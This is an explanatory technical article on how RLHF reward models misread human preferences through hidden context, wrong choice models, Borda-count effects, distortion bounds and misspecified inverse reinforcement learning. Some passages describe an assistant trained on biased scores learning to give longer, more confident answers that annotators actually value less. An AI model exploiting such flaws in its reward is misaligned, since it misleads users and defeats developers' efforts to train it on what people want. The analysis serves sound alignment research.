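# How reward models misread human preferences: hidden context and wrong models of human choice

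## How comparisons between answers become a reward score

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI assistant's answers. Developers train it on human judgments, usually choices between two answers to the same request, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People can often pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't write down what makes an answer good, and RLHF relies on this.

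The data contain only people's choices, so developers have to infer the values behind them. To do this, they assume a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each choice for given values. If people choose differently than the model assumes, or if something that influenced their choices is missing from the data, the scores can be wrong no matter how many comparisons the developers collect.

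### From comparisons to a trained assistant

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each judgment took three to five seconds on average. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped the pairs marked as impossible to compare.

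With assistants, people compare written answers instead of clips. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers that people have written. They then sample several answers to each request and ask annotators, the people who supply the judgments, which is better. To build the reward model they often take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer and attach one that outputs a single number. In the final step a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the assistant to maximise

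$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to request $x$, $\pi$ is the assistant's probability distribution over answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that distribution before this step. The KL term measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\tau)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The odds of one answer over another therefore grow exponentially with the gap between their scores, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow at this stage.

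Not every developer follows all of these steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, but its loss contains the same choice model, as Liu and colleagues show. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the unchanged assistant and returns the one with the highest score. Some developers take their comparisons from another AI model to save money. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, they can train on the check itself. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats preference training as one of three parts of current practice, alongside instruction tuning and training on checkable rewards; it is used for style and preferences that are hard to quantify, which are presumably also the matters on which reasonable people differ most.

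### The Bradley-Terry and Boltzmann formulas

The usual choice model comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Put differently, the log-odds of preferring A equal the gap between the two scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

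$$L(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big)$$

over all comparisons, with $y^+$ the answer the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Since only differences enter, adding the same number to every answer to a request changes no prediction, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

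Boltzmann rationality is the general form of the same rule. In the version of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a person facing a set of options $C$ picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. A negative value describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Comparisons reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the value gap, so careful annotators who see a small gap can produce the same data as careless annotators who see a large one.

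### What the formulas take for granted

A reward model of this kind has no input for the person who made the judgment. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) first writes a preference as depending on the request, the two answers and the individual user, then states the Bradley-Terry assumption, which leaves out the user. The method assumes that all annotators share one set of values. Halpern and colleagues note that when annotators conflict, it treats their judgments as noisy observations of a common truth.

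The errors must also be independent. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the individual comparisons. This is valid only if, once the scores are known, a mistake on one comparison doesn't help predict mistakes on others. A habit that many annotators share, such as a bias toward long answers, breaks this condition.

Finally, the rate at which people err is assumed to depend only on the score gap. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) specifies that the perceived difference between two answers follows a logistic distribution centred on the true gap, with its scale fixed at one. It is plausible that people err more when the gap is small, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotators make more errors when their preference is slight than when it is strong. The exact shape of the relationship is more doubtful. Christiano and colleagues had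 already departed from it by assuming a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, because people make some slips no matter how obvious the right choice is. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated human teachers, includes some who flip their answer at a fixed rate and short-sighted ones who give more weight to the end of a clip.

Researchers kept the rule despite this, largely because it is convenient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons are simple to collect and map naturally onto such a formula. The loss is smooth, so the standard training methods for neural networks can minimise it. Psychologists and economists had also used the rule for decades.

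Jeon and colleagues add a justification for the Boltzmann formula based on the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose a person settles for good enough, so the average value of their choices is $\varepsilon$ below that of the best option. Many probability distributions fit that description. If we know nothing else about the person, the principle is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, because it adds no further information. The Boltzmann formula gives that distribution. Each $\varepsilon$ corresponds to exactly one $\beta$, and a larger $\varepsilon$ means a smaller $\beta$.

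This is a reasonable argument for a choice among many options, but it adds little for a choice between two. When two answers differ in value, the average shortfall alone determines how often the person picks the worse one, so maximizing entropy has no further effect. The derivation also doesn't require $\beta$ to be the same for easy and hard pairs, which a reward model with a single fixed $\beta$ needs. And the argument holds only if nothing else is known, so it doesn't apply when a developer knows that annotators lean towards confident prose.

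### One win rate, three crowds

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B in 75% of comparisons. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training as adjusting the predicted win rate until it matches the observed one. For a score gap $g$, the average loss is $-0.75\log\sigma(g) - 0.25\log\sigma(-g)$, which is lowest when $\sigma(g) = 0.75$, or $g = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The loss per comparison is 0.562 at this gap, compared with 0.693 at a gap of zero and 0.799 at an overconfident gap of 3. With the 10% allowance for random answers, the same win rate would give a gap of $\ln 3.5 \approx 1.25$, so the size of the gap depends on the choice model.

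A gap of 1.10 triples the assistant's odds of giving A instead of B at $\tau = 1$ and multiplies them by about 59,000 at $\tau = 0.1$. It therefore matters a lot what the 75% means, and at least three different kinds of crowd could have produced it.

In a careless crowd, everyone values A more but picks the wrong answer a quarter of the time. This is the crowd the formula describes. That error rate is plausible, as *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites an earlier study in which people erred in 12% to 37% of comparisons.

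In a split crowd, three quarters of the people always prefer A and one quarter always prefer B. This is systematic disagreement, and everyone, including the minority, accurately reports what they want.

In a swayed crowd, people value B more, but A's length or confident tone pulls them towards A. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. As an invented example, suppose B is better by 0.5 but A's style adds 1.6 to its appeal. The net gap is again 1.10, and A again wins 75% of the time. The formula has no term for this kind of error, because the error pushes in one direction and does not average out.

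The crowds would respond differently to further tests. The figures below assume that any random mistakes are independent each time and that style does not affect choices in the careless and split crowds.

| | Same person, asked twice, repeats the choice | A's win rate after an editor equalises length and tone | Answer that people's own values favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless crowd | 62.5% | 75% | A |
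| Split crowd | 100% | 75% | Depends on how much each side cares |
| Swayed crowd | 62.5% | 38% | B |

Repeating the question reveals the split crowd, but it cannot distinguish carelessness from a shared bias. Distinguishing them requires changing the answers or checking them against facts that do not come from the annotators. The last column also matters, because an answer can lose most comparisons and still have the higher average value. Suppose A is worth one unit more than B to each person in the 75% majority of the split crowd, and B is worth four units more than A to each person in the 25% minority. B then loses three comparisons in four, but its average value is 0.25 units higher than A's.

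### What more data can settle

Some uncertainty about a score comes from having too little data. With 100 independent comparisons, a 75% win rate gives an estimated score gap of 1.10, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.65 to 1.55. With 10,000 comparisons and the same win rate, the interval shrinks to about 1.05 to 1.14.

All three crowds produce exactly the same win rate, so no number of comparisons between A and B will reveal which crowd made the comparisons. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would fit several explanations. It can also happen with ordinary populations. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences.

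Misspecification is a different fault, in which the true process lies outside the set of processes the model can represent. It can't be detected from a single pair of answers, because some score gap reproduces any win rate other than 0% or 100%. It can become detectable with three answers. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C, a quarter rank them B, C, A, and a quarter C, A, B, and they always choose according to their rankings. A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the two score gaps add up, so A should beat C 90% of the time, but in this population it does so exactly half the time.

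No three scores fit all of these rates. If annotators see each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict that A beats B in 58% of comparisons and beats C in 67%, and even a billion comparisons would not change these predictions. The data do lead to a single set of scores, but those scores don't describe these people accurately. Jeon and colleagues, who favour the Boltzmann rule, accept that a robot with a misspecified model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

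### Hidden context, and which averages anyone wants

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. It writes the value of an answer $a$ as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context. The probability that A beats B in a comparison is the share of cases of $z$ in which $u(A,z)$ exceeds $u(B,z)$, with ties counting as half.

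The variable $z$ can be the identity of the annotator, as in the split crowd, or a circumstance visible to the annotator but missing from the reward model's input, such as the date. When developers merge comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, $z$ can be the labelling instruction. It can also be a lapse of judgment, because a person who misjudges each answer by a random amount is formally the same as a person whose values depend on a hidden random number. In the swayed crowd, $z$ is how strongly style influences the annotator at that moment.

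Using the single variable $z$ lets one theorem cover both disagreement and irrationality. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, for instance, that standard training ranks answers by Borda count, or how often each beats the others on average over $z$. But the notation doesn't distinguish disagreement from irrationality, and the difference matters to anyone who uses the score. When $z$ is a person, averaging over it is one way to settle a conflict between people with a legitimate claim to be heard. People can dispute the method and whether strong feelings should count for more, but the developer may well want some form of averaging.

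When $z$ is a mistake, its average shouldn't be in the score. In the swayed crowd, the score would count the 1.6 units of pull from length and tone as value, and an assistant trained on that score would learn to give the longer, more confident answer, which these same annotators value less. To remove the pull, a developer has to decide which part of $z$ is value and which part is error, but the comparisons don't include that information.

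## Proofs about hidden context: what a single score averages

A reward model gives each answer one score even when annotators disagree about it, so training averages over everything the data leave out about the annotators and their circumstances. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the resulting scores rank answers by how often they win comparisons with other answers, which can differ from the order of how much people value them.

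### Why the fit follows Borda count

As before, the win rate $p(a,b)$ is the share of cases in which $u(a,z)$ exceeds $u(b,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context. A slight advantage counts the same as an enormous one, so the win rate does not reflect the strength of the preference.

Suppose developers collect unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of options, and let the reward model give each option any score at all. The Bradley-Terry loss is then

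$$L(r) = -\sum_{a\neq b} p(a,b)\,\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),$$

and its slope with respect to one option's score $r(a)$ is

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\big[\sigma(r(a)-r(c)) - p(a,c)\big].$$

At the minimum every such slope is zero. For each option, the predicted win rates therefore add up to the same total as the observed ones, even if no single prediction is right. Now add the option's comparison with itself, which counts as a tie on both sides:

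$$\sum_{c}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \tfrac12+\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c).$$

The right-hand side is the option's Borda count multiplied by the number of options. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every option. So one option has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give a similar proof and trace the identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

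The theorem describes an ideal case. With limited data, chance can change how the options rank. A real reward model is a neural network that scores many requests with the same parameters, so training can't adjust each answer's score independently. If an option wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores, which makes the solution finite and unique without changing the ranking.

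Even in the ideal case, the theorem covers only the order of the scores. The gaps between scores, which determine how far training moves the assistant, are not differences in Borda count.

### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose AI assistant helps high school students with college applications. The company asks its customers, most of them from high-income families, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most would prefer other content, so RLHF trains the assistant to leave the information out.

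They give no utilities for this example, but some illustrative numbers make the problem plain. Let the information be worth +10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to the other 80%, compared with an answer that omits it. Its expected utility is

$$0.2\times 10 + 0.8\times(-1) = 1.2,$$

so including it is better on average. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, and the fitted score gap is $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or about −1.39. At $\tau = 1$, that gap cuts the assistant's odds of including the information to a quarter of what they were. At $\tau = 0.1$ it cuts them by a factor of about a million.

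The gap stays at −1.39 whether the grant information is worth 1,000 or only 1 to the students who need it. If the information is worth only 1, the expected utility is −0.6 and leaving it out is right.

In principle, ratings would avoid this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on people's utilities recovers the expected utility of each option, which is 1.2 here. But this requires everyone to report utilities on a common scale, which is difficult, and people chose comparisons because they are easier.

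They also rewrite the Borda count as an average over $z$, with each option's utility replaced by its percentile among all the options for that $z$. If utilities are roughly normally distributed, moving an option further into the tail barely changes its percentile, so extreme likes and dislikes count for less than in expected utility. This hurts the low-income students. It could also be a safeguard, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the same property as a preference for broadly acceptable answers, and mention the classic complaint that it favours bland ones.

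### How a third answer changes the order of two others

The Borda count follows the majority when there are two options, but can go against it when there are three. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its average is 0.6. B beats A in only 40%, but everyone prefers B to C, so B's average is higher, at 0.7.

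The Bradley-Terry fit therefore ranks B first, about 0.31 above A. It predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. Removing C from the data reverses the order of A and B, even though no annotator's preference between them has changed.

The fitted scores can also contradict both the majority's preference and expected utility. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a risky option has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. A safer option has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and a third has a utility of 2 for everyone. The risky option has the highest expected utility (6, compared with 2.8 for the safer option and 2 for the third) and wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The safer option still gets the highest score because it beats the third option 90% of the time, which raises its average win rate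 to 65%, above the risky option's 60%.

These results depend on which pairs developers ask about. Halpern and colleagues generalise the theorem to data in which both answers in a pair are drawn independently from some distribution. The Borda count then weights each competing answer by how often it appears. In the 60/40 example, B leads only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers.

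Developers usually sample answers from a language model, so a number like this may reflect little more than how the model tends to phrase its answers. A model often produces many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that these near-duplicates can shift the scores of other answers. Suppose the sample contains three versions of A, two of B and one of C. C's share is now a sixth and A leads, again with no change in anyone's opinion.

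Developers can also change the rule unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the split as noise. Training on these labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. This rule puts A first in the 60/40 example. The result is worse in the grant example, because the information now loses every comparison instead of four in five.

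### When the order is right, and what no method can recover

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a positive result (their Theorem 3.2). The theorem treats a person's utility for an answer as the answer's average utility plus a residual. If the residuals for all the answers are independent and follow the same distribution, and small differences between them can occur in both directions, the fitted scores rank the answers by average utility. This is because when answer A has a higher average than answer B, A's utilities have the same distribution as B's, shifted upwards. A therefore beats any third answer at least as often as B does, and it beats B more than half the time.

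Lasting disagreement doesn't by itself break this condition. Poetry readers could have strong, permanent tastes, and the fit would still recover the average order if each reader's taste for each poem were an independent draw from one distribution.

The condition fails when some answers divide people more than others. In the grant example, the residual for including the information is +8.8 for low-income students and −2.2 for everyone else, while the residual for omitting it is always zero. The condition can also fail when the residuals are symmetric. Suppose A is worth 0.5 on average, with normally distributed residuals that have a standard deviation of 10, while B is worth 0 to everyone and C is worth −1 to everyone. A wins 52% of its comparisons with B and 56% with C. B always beats C, so B's average win rate is 74%, compared with 54% for A. B therefore gets the higher score even though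 it is worth less on average.

Independence is also doubtful for written answers, because someone who dislikes hedging will mark down every hedged answer. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so breaking them doesn't always change the order. Still, they are demanding enough that a developer shouldn't assume the scores are expected utilities.

A different training method would not remove the problem, because no deterministic method can always recover the expected-utility order from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data (Theorem 3.4). The proof uses two populations in which A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average is +1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so they produce identical comparison data. A deterministic method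 must therefore give both the same scores, and it gets one of them wrong. The theorem also applies to a reward model that outputs a range of scores, if someone then ranks answers by their average score.

The proof assumes that people always pick what they value more. If they instead make Bradley-Terry errors with $\beta = 1$, B wins 61% of comparisons in the population where it is better on average and 39% in the population where it is worse. The errors carry information because people with less at stake make more of them. Much of the later theory assumes that real errors follow this pattern closely enough to be useful, which is an empirical question.

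### An incentive to misreport

If training works like a vote, annotators can vote tactically. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is a known weakness of Borda count, because participants can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

In the 60/40 example, the 60% who like A best also prefer B to C. If they report this honestly, B wins with an average of 0.7. If more than a third of them claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls below A's 0.6 and A wins. B's supporters can't counter this by changing their own answers, because they already rank B first and A last.

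This proves that an incentive exists, but not that annotators act on it. A contractor who judges a few random pairs has little to gain from lying and little idea which answers are close rivals. An organised group of users whose feedback trains a product has more to gain and can coordinate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

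### Distortion: how much average utility the method loses

The theorems so far show that the order can be wrong, but a wrong order may cost a little or a lot. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost with an idea from voting theory:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained assistant}}.$$

They take the worst case over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 3 means some population gets only a third of the utility it could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, because the ratio would be meaningless if they could be negative.

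The grant example fits this scale if including the information is worth 1 to low-income students and 0 to everyone else, while omitting it is worth 0.1 to high-income students and 0 to everyone else. The average value is 0.2 with the information and 0.08 without it, so an assistant that omits it has a distortion of 2.5. If omitting it were worth only 0.001 to high-income students, the ratio would be 250. People who always choose what they value more would still choose the information in only 20% of comparisons, however small that value became above 0, so the ratio has no upper limit.

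Gölz and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each user makes Bradley-Terry errors based on their own utilities, with the same $\beta$ for everyone. The largest possible utility gap is 1, so $\beta$ describes how reliably people choose between two options that far apart. If they pick the worse one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6.

Under this assumption, the grant information does better. At $\beta = 1$ it wins 53% of comparisons and gets the higher score, because low-income students have more at stake and choose more reliably, while high-income students have so little at stake that they choose almost at random. At $\beta = 10$ the high-income students make fewer errors, and the information's win rate drops to 42%. At $\beta \approx 5.04$, every comparison is an even split.

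That even split is the basis of a general lower bound. Imagine 99 answers without the information and one with it. At $\beta \approx 5.04$, all 100 win exactly half their comparisons, and no method can find the valuable one except by luck. Gölz and colleagues use a population of this type to prove that, with many answers and one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

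The formula measures how far the Bradley-Terry curve is from a straight line. If win rates rose in proportion to utility gaps, averaging them would recover average utilities exactly. But the curve flattens as the gap grows, so a strong preference moves the win rate less than proportionally. The factor is the curve's slope at a gap of 0 divided by the slope of the straight line joining its points at gaps of 0 and 1. At $\beta = 4.6$ it is 2.34.

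Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still holds for a broad class of methods, including standard RLHF, when each annotator gives several comparisons, even though a method could in principle use patterns in those comparisons to infer the annotator's type.

They then compare RLHF with Nash learning, a method that skips the scores and looks for a policy (a probability distribution over answers) that no permitted rival beats in more than half of comparisons on average. The results depend on whether developers limit how far training can move the assistant from its starting point, measured by KL divergence:

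| | No limit on movement | KL limit on movement |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method, one comparison per user | About β/2 (2.34 at β = 4.6) | About β/2 |
| Nash learning | Matches the lower bound | Matches the lower bound |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β when β is large, at most the square of the lower bound (5.5 at β = 4.6) | Can grow exponentially with β |

If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, so that some answers tend to be compared with particular others, RLHF's distortion under a KL limit has no upper bound for any $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues raise this as a concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, and its users bring very different tasks.

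### The exponential result and the reply

The exponential loss comes from comparing answers with one that the assistant rarely produces. This example follows the construction of Gölz and colleagues, with invented figures and $\beta = 4.6$. For 96% of users, answer $a$ is worth 0.22, $b$ is worth 0 and $c$ is worth 1. For the remaining 4%, $b$ is worth 1, and $a$ and $c$ are worth 0. On average, $a$ is worth 0.21 and $b$ is worth 0.04, and $a$ beats $b$ in 70% of direct comparisons.

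Now suppose that 99% of the answers in the comparison data are $c$. The scores of $a$ and $b$ then depend almost entirely on how often each beats $c$. Both usually lose, but a few people like $b$ a lot. As a result, $b$ wins 4.9% of the time and $a$ wins 4.6%, so the fit ranks $b$ above $a$.

This does no harm if the assistant can give $c$, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But if the starting assistant produces $a$ and $b$ half the time each and $c$ almost never, a KL limit lets training shift probability between $a$ and $b$ but barely increase the probability of $c$. RLHF then moves the assistant to $b$, and users get about a fifth of the utility they could have had. At $\beta = 10$, with a smaller minority and $c$ even more dominant in the data, the same construction gives users about 1/500 of the utility they could have had.

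In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argued in reply, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, that this loss comes from the mismatch, not from RLHF itself. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The 2026 paper analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, which keeps scores within a fixed range. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the log of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the starting assistant. In what they call a representative regime of the KL penalty, distortion grows in proportion to $\beta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the comparison data and the starting assistant have the same distribution of answers, distortion is of order $\beta$, which is the best any method can achieve up to a constant factor.

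The construction above shows how large the mismatch has to be. With these figures, the fitted score of $b$ is only 0.026 above that of $a$, while $c$ is 3.0 above $b$. Making the assistant prefer $b$ to $a$ by 20 to 1 requires a $\tau$ of about 0.009, which also multiplies the odds of $c$ over $b$ by more than $10^{100}$. Unless the starting assistant gives $c$ a probability smaller than one in $10^{100}$, RLHF will move it to $c$, the best answer. This example is consistent with the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

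The two papers don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions. Gölz and colleagues allow the comparison data and the starting assistant to differ without limit, and explicitly leave open the case in which the two match. Oko and colleagues limit the difference and also clip the scores. Assuming a limited difference seems reasonable when developers collect comparisons on the assistant's own recent answers. It is less safe when they reuse a dataset of other models' answers, which the assistant might rarely write itself.

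Both papers assume that every user's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the same $\beta$, and this may be the weakest part of their positive results. If attention varies between groups, the more attentive group gets extra weight, because answering carefully looks the same in the data as having more at stake. Neither guarantee covers a bias that pulls everyone towards the same wrong answer. The guarantees also weaken as people become more consistent, and at perfect consistency the bound is infinite.

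Worst-case distortion is also a poor guide to typical distortion. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, with choices that followed the ratings exactly, so the theory gave no guarantee. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served of six overlapping groups, which were defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. A method given each person's group memberships reduced this to 1.08.

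These losses are small, but the test was mild. A KL limit kept every policy fairly close to an even mix of four coffees, and RLHF itself was not tested. The 1.12 for the even mix, which involved no training, is more troubling. Nash learning raised average utility across the whole population but lowered it for several groups. Its worst-served group did worse, relative to the best single mix for that group, than it would have with coffees picked at random.

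## Proofs about wrong models of human choice

People don't always err the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes, so developers need to know how much a wrong choice model distorts the values they infer.

Most of the theory concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from the actions a person takes. Comparing two answers is the smallest case, with one decision and two possible actions. Only some of the results carry over to comparisons.

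### One behaviour, many explanations

What people do depends on what they want and how they choose actions to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part a planner. A planner takes a reward and returns an action for every situation, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, so every reward-planner pair that produces those actions fits the evidence equally well.

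Suppose an annotator always picks the shorter of two answers. At least three explanations fit:

| What the annotator values | How the annotator chooses | What the assistant should write |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Picks the answer they value more | Short answers |
| Long answers | Picks the answer they value less | Long answers |
| Neither | Clicks the shorter answer out of habit | Either |

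More comparisons won't show which of these explanations is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the ambiguity still remains. Asking the annotator doesn't resolve it either, because answering is also an action, and someone who reliably acts against their own values might misreport them too.

The Boltzmann formula has the same problem. Annotators pick A 75% of the time if β = 1 and they value A 1.10 more than B, but also if β = −1 and they value B 1.10 more than A. A developer who fixes β at 1 excludes the second group by assumption.

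Any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem about regret, the shortfall from the best achievable value. They show that whatever a system does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward that fits the evidence.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

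When several explanations fit the same behaviour, the usual approach is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The habit explanation is almost that short, because it only adds a reward of zero to the behaviour. Another explanation, which gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, is only a line or two longer.

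A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must specify where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Behaviour alone doesn't determine how much of this effect counts as error. People disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about length as a conjecture, since a formal definition of "sensible" would come close to solving the whole problem.

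Their result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back adds only a few symbols to the program. A preference for short programs therefore barely distinguishes what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, and the proof covers only languages that can express operations such as a sign change briefly. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would have to know that explanation already. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the method still fails if it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

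### What extra assumptions can do

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are plausible. The Boltzmann formula with a positive β is one such assumption, but they consider it too strong because it rules out systematic bias. They hope a weaker set of assumptions would let a program learn the rest from data.

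Such assumptions might come from how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that his hand is even better. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. An observer could tell them apart from her reasoning if the observer knew which of her thoughts refer to the cards and which to Bob.

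The choice of planner also affects whether a system can recognise manipulation. If an advertisement manipulates people into buying a product, a system that assumes buyers are rational will conclude that they like the product. A system with a different planner could conclude that the advertisement overrode what they wanted, and both explanations predict the same sales.

### Errors in β, the discount rate and the dynamics

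Reward modeling avoids the general problem by assuming a specific model of human choice. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors in the choice model still leave a usable reward.

They assume unlimited data and a program that finds a reward under which its model reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. They then apply two standards. Under the weaker one, the inferred reward must have the same best policies as the true reward. Under the stronger one, it must rank all policies in the same order. For the Boltzmann model, their theorems give these results:

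| What the model gets wrong | Best policies still correct? | Full ranking still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is still the most likely one | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The discount rate | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The dynamics | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A model that assumes people always choose perfectly tolerates no error at all, even under the weaker standard.

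An error in β doesn't change the ranking, because it rescales every value gap by the same factor. The scale does affect RLHF training, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ, but developers can correct for this by adjusting τ. The guarantee of a correct ranking requires one β for the whole dataset, so it no longer applies if annotators judge medical questions more carefully than poems.

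The second row of the table only partly applies to Bradley-Terry comparisons. Suppose everyone values A above B and B above C, but finds A hard to judge. A beats each of the others 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. In every pair, the better answer wins more than half the time, but B gets a higher score than A because its average win rate is 74% and A's is 51%. The theorem still holds because it applies only when some reward reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, and no three Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these win rates.

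The discount rate γ multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. Suppose a person can get a reward of 1 after one step or a reward of 3 after five steps. The person is short-sighted, with γ = 0.7, so they value the options at 0.70 and 0.50 and, at β = 1, slightly prefer the early one. A program that assumes γ = 0.95 and knows the early reward is worth 1 must infer from this behaviour that the later reward is worth 0.97 instead of 3. It will then choose the early reward for this person, although at γ = 0.95 the later one is worth more than twice as much.

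Wrong assumptions about the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes, cause similar errors. Suppose a safe route gives a reward of 1 and a risky route gives 1.2 only if it succeeds. A traveller believes the risky route succeeds 95% of the time and so tends to choose it, but the true rate is 70%, which makes the safe route better on average. A program that assumes the traveller knows the true rate will attribute this choice to a stronger desire for the risky route's outcome. It therefore infers a reward of 1.63 for success and recommends the risky route.

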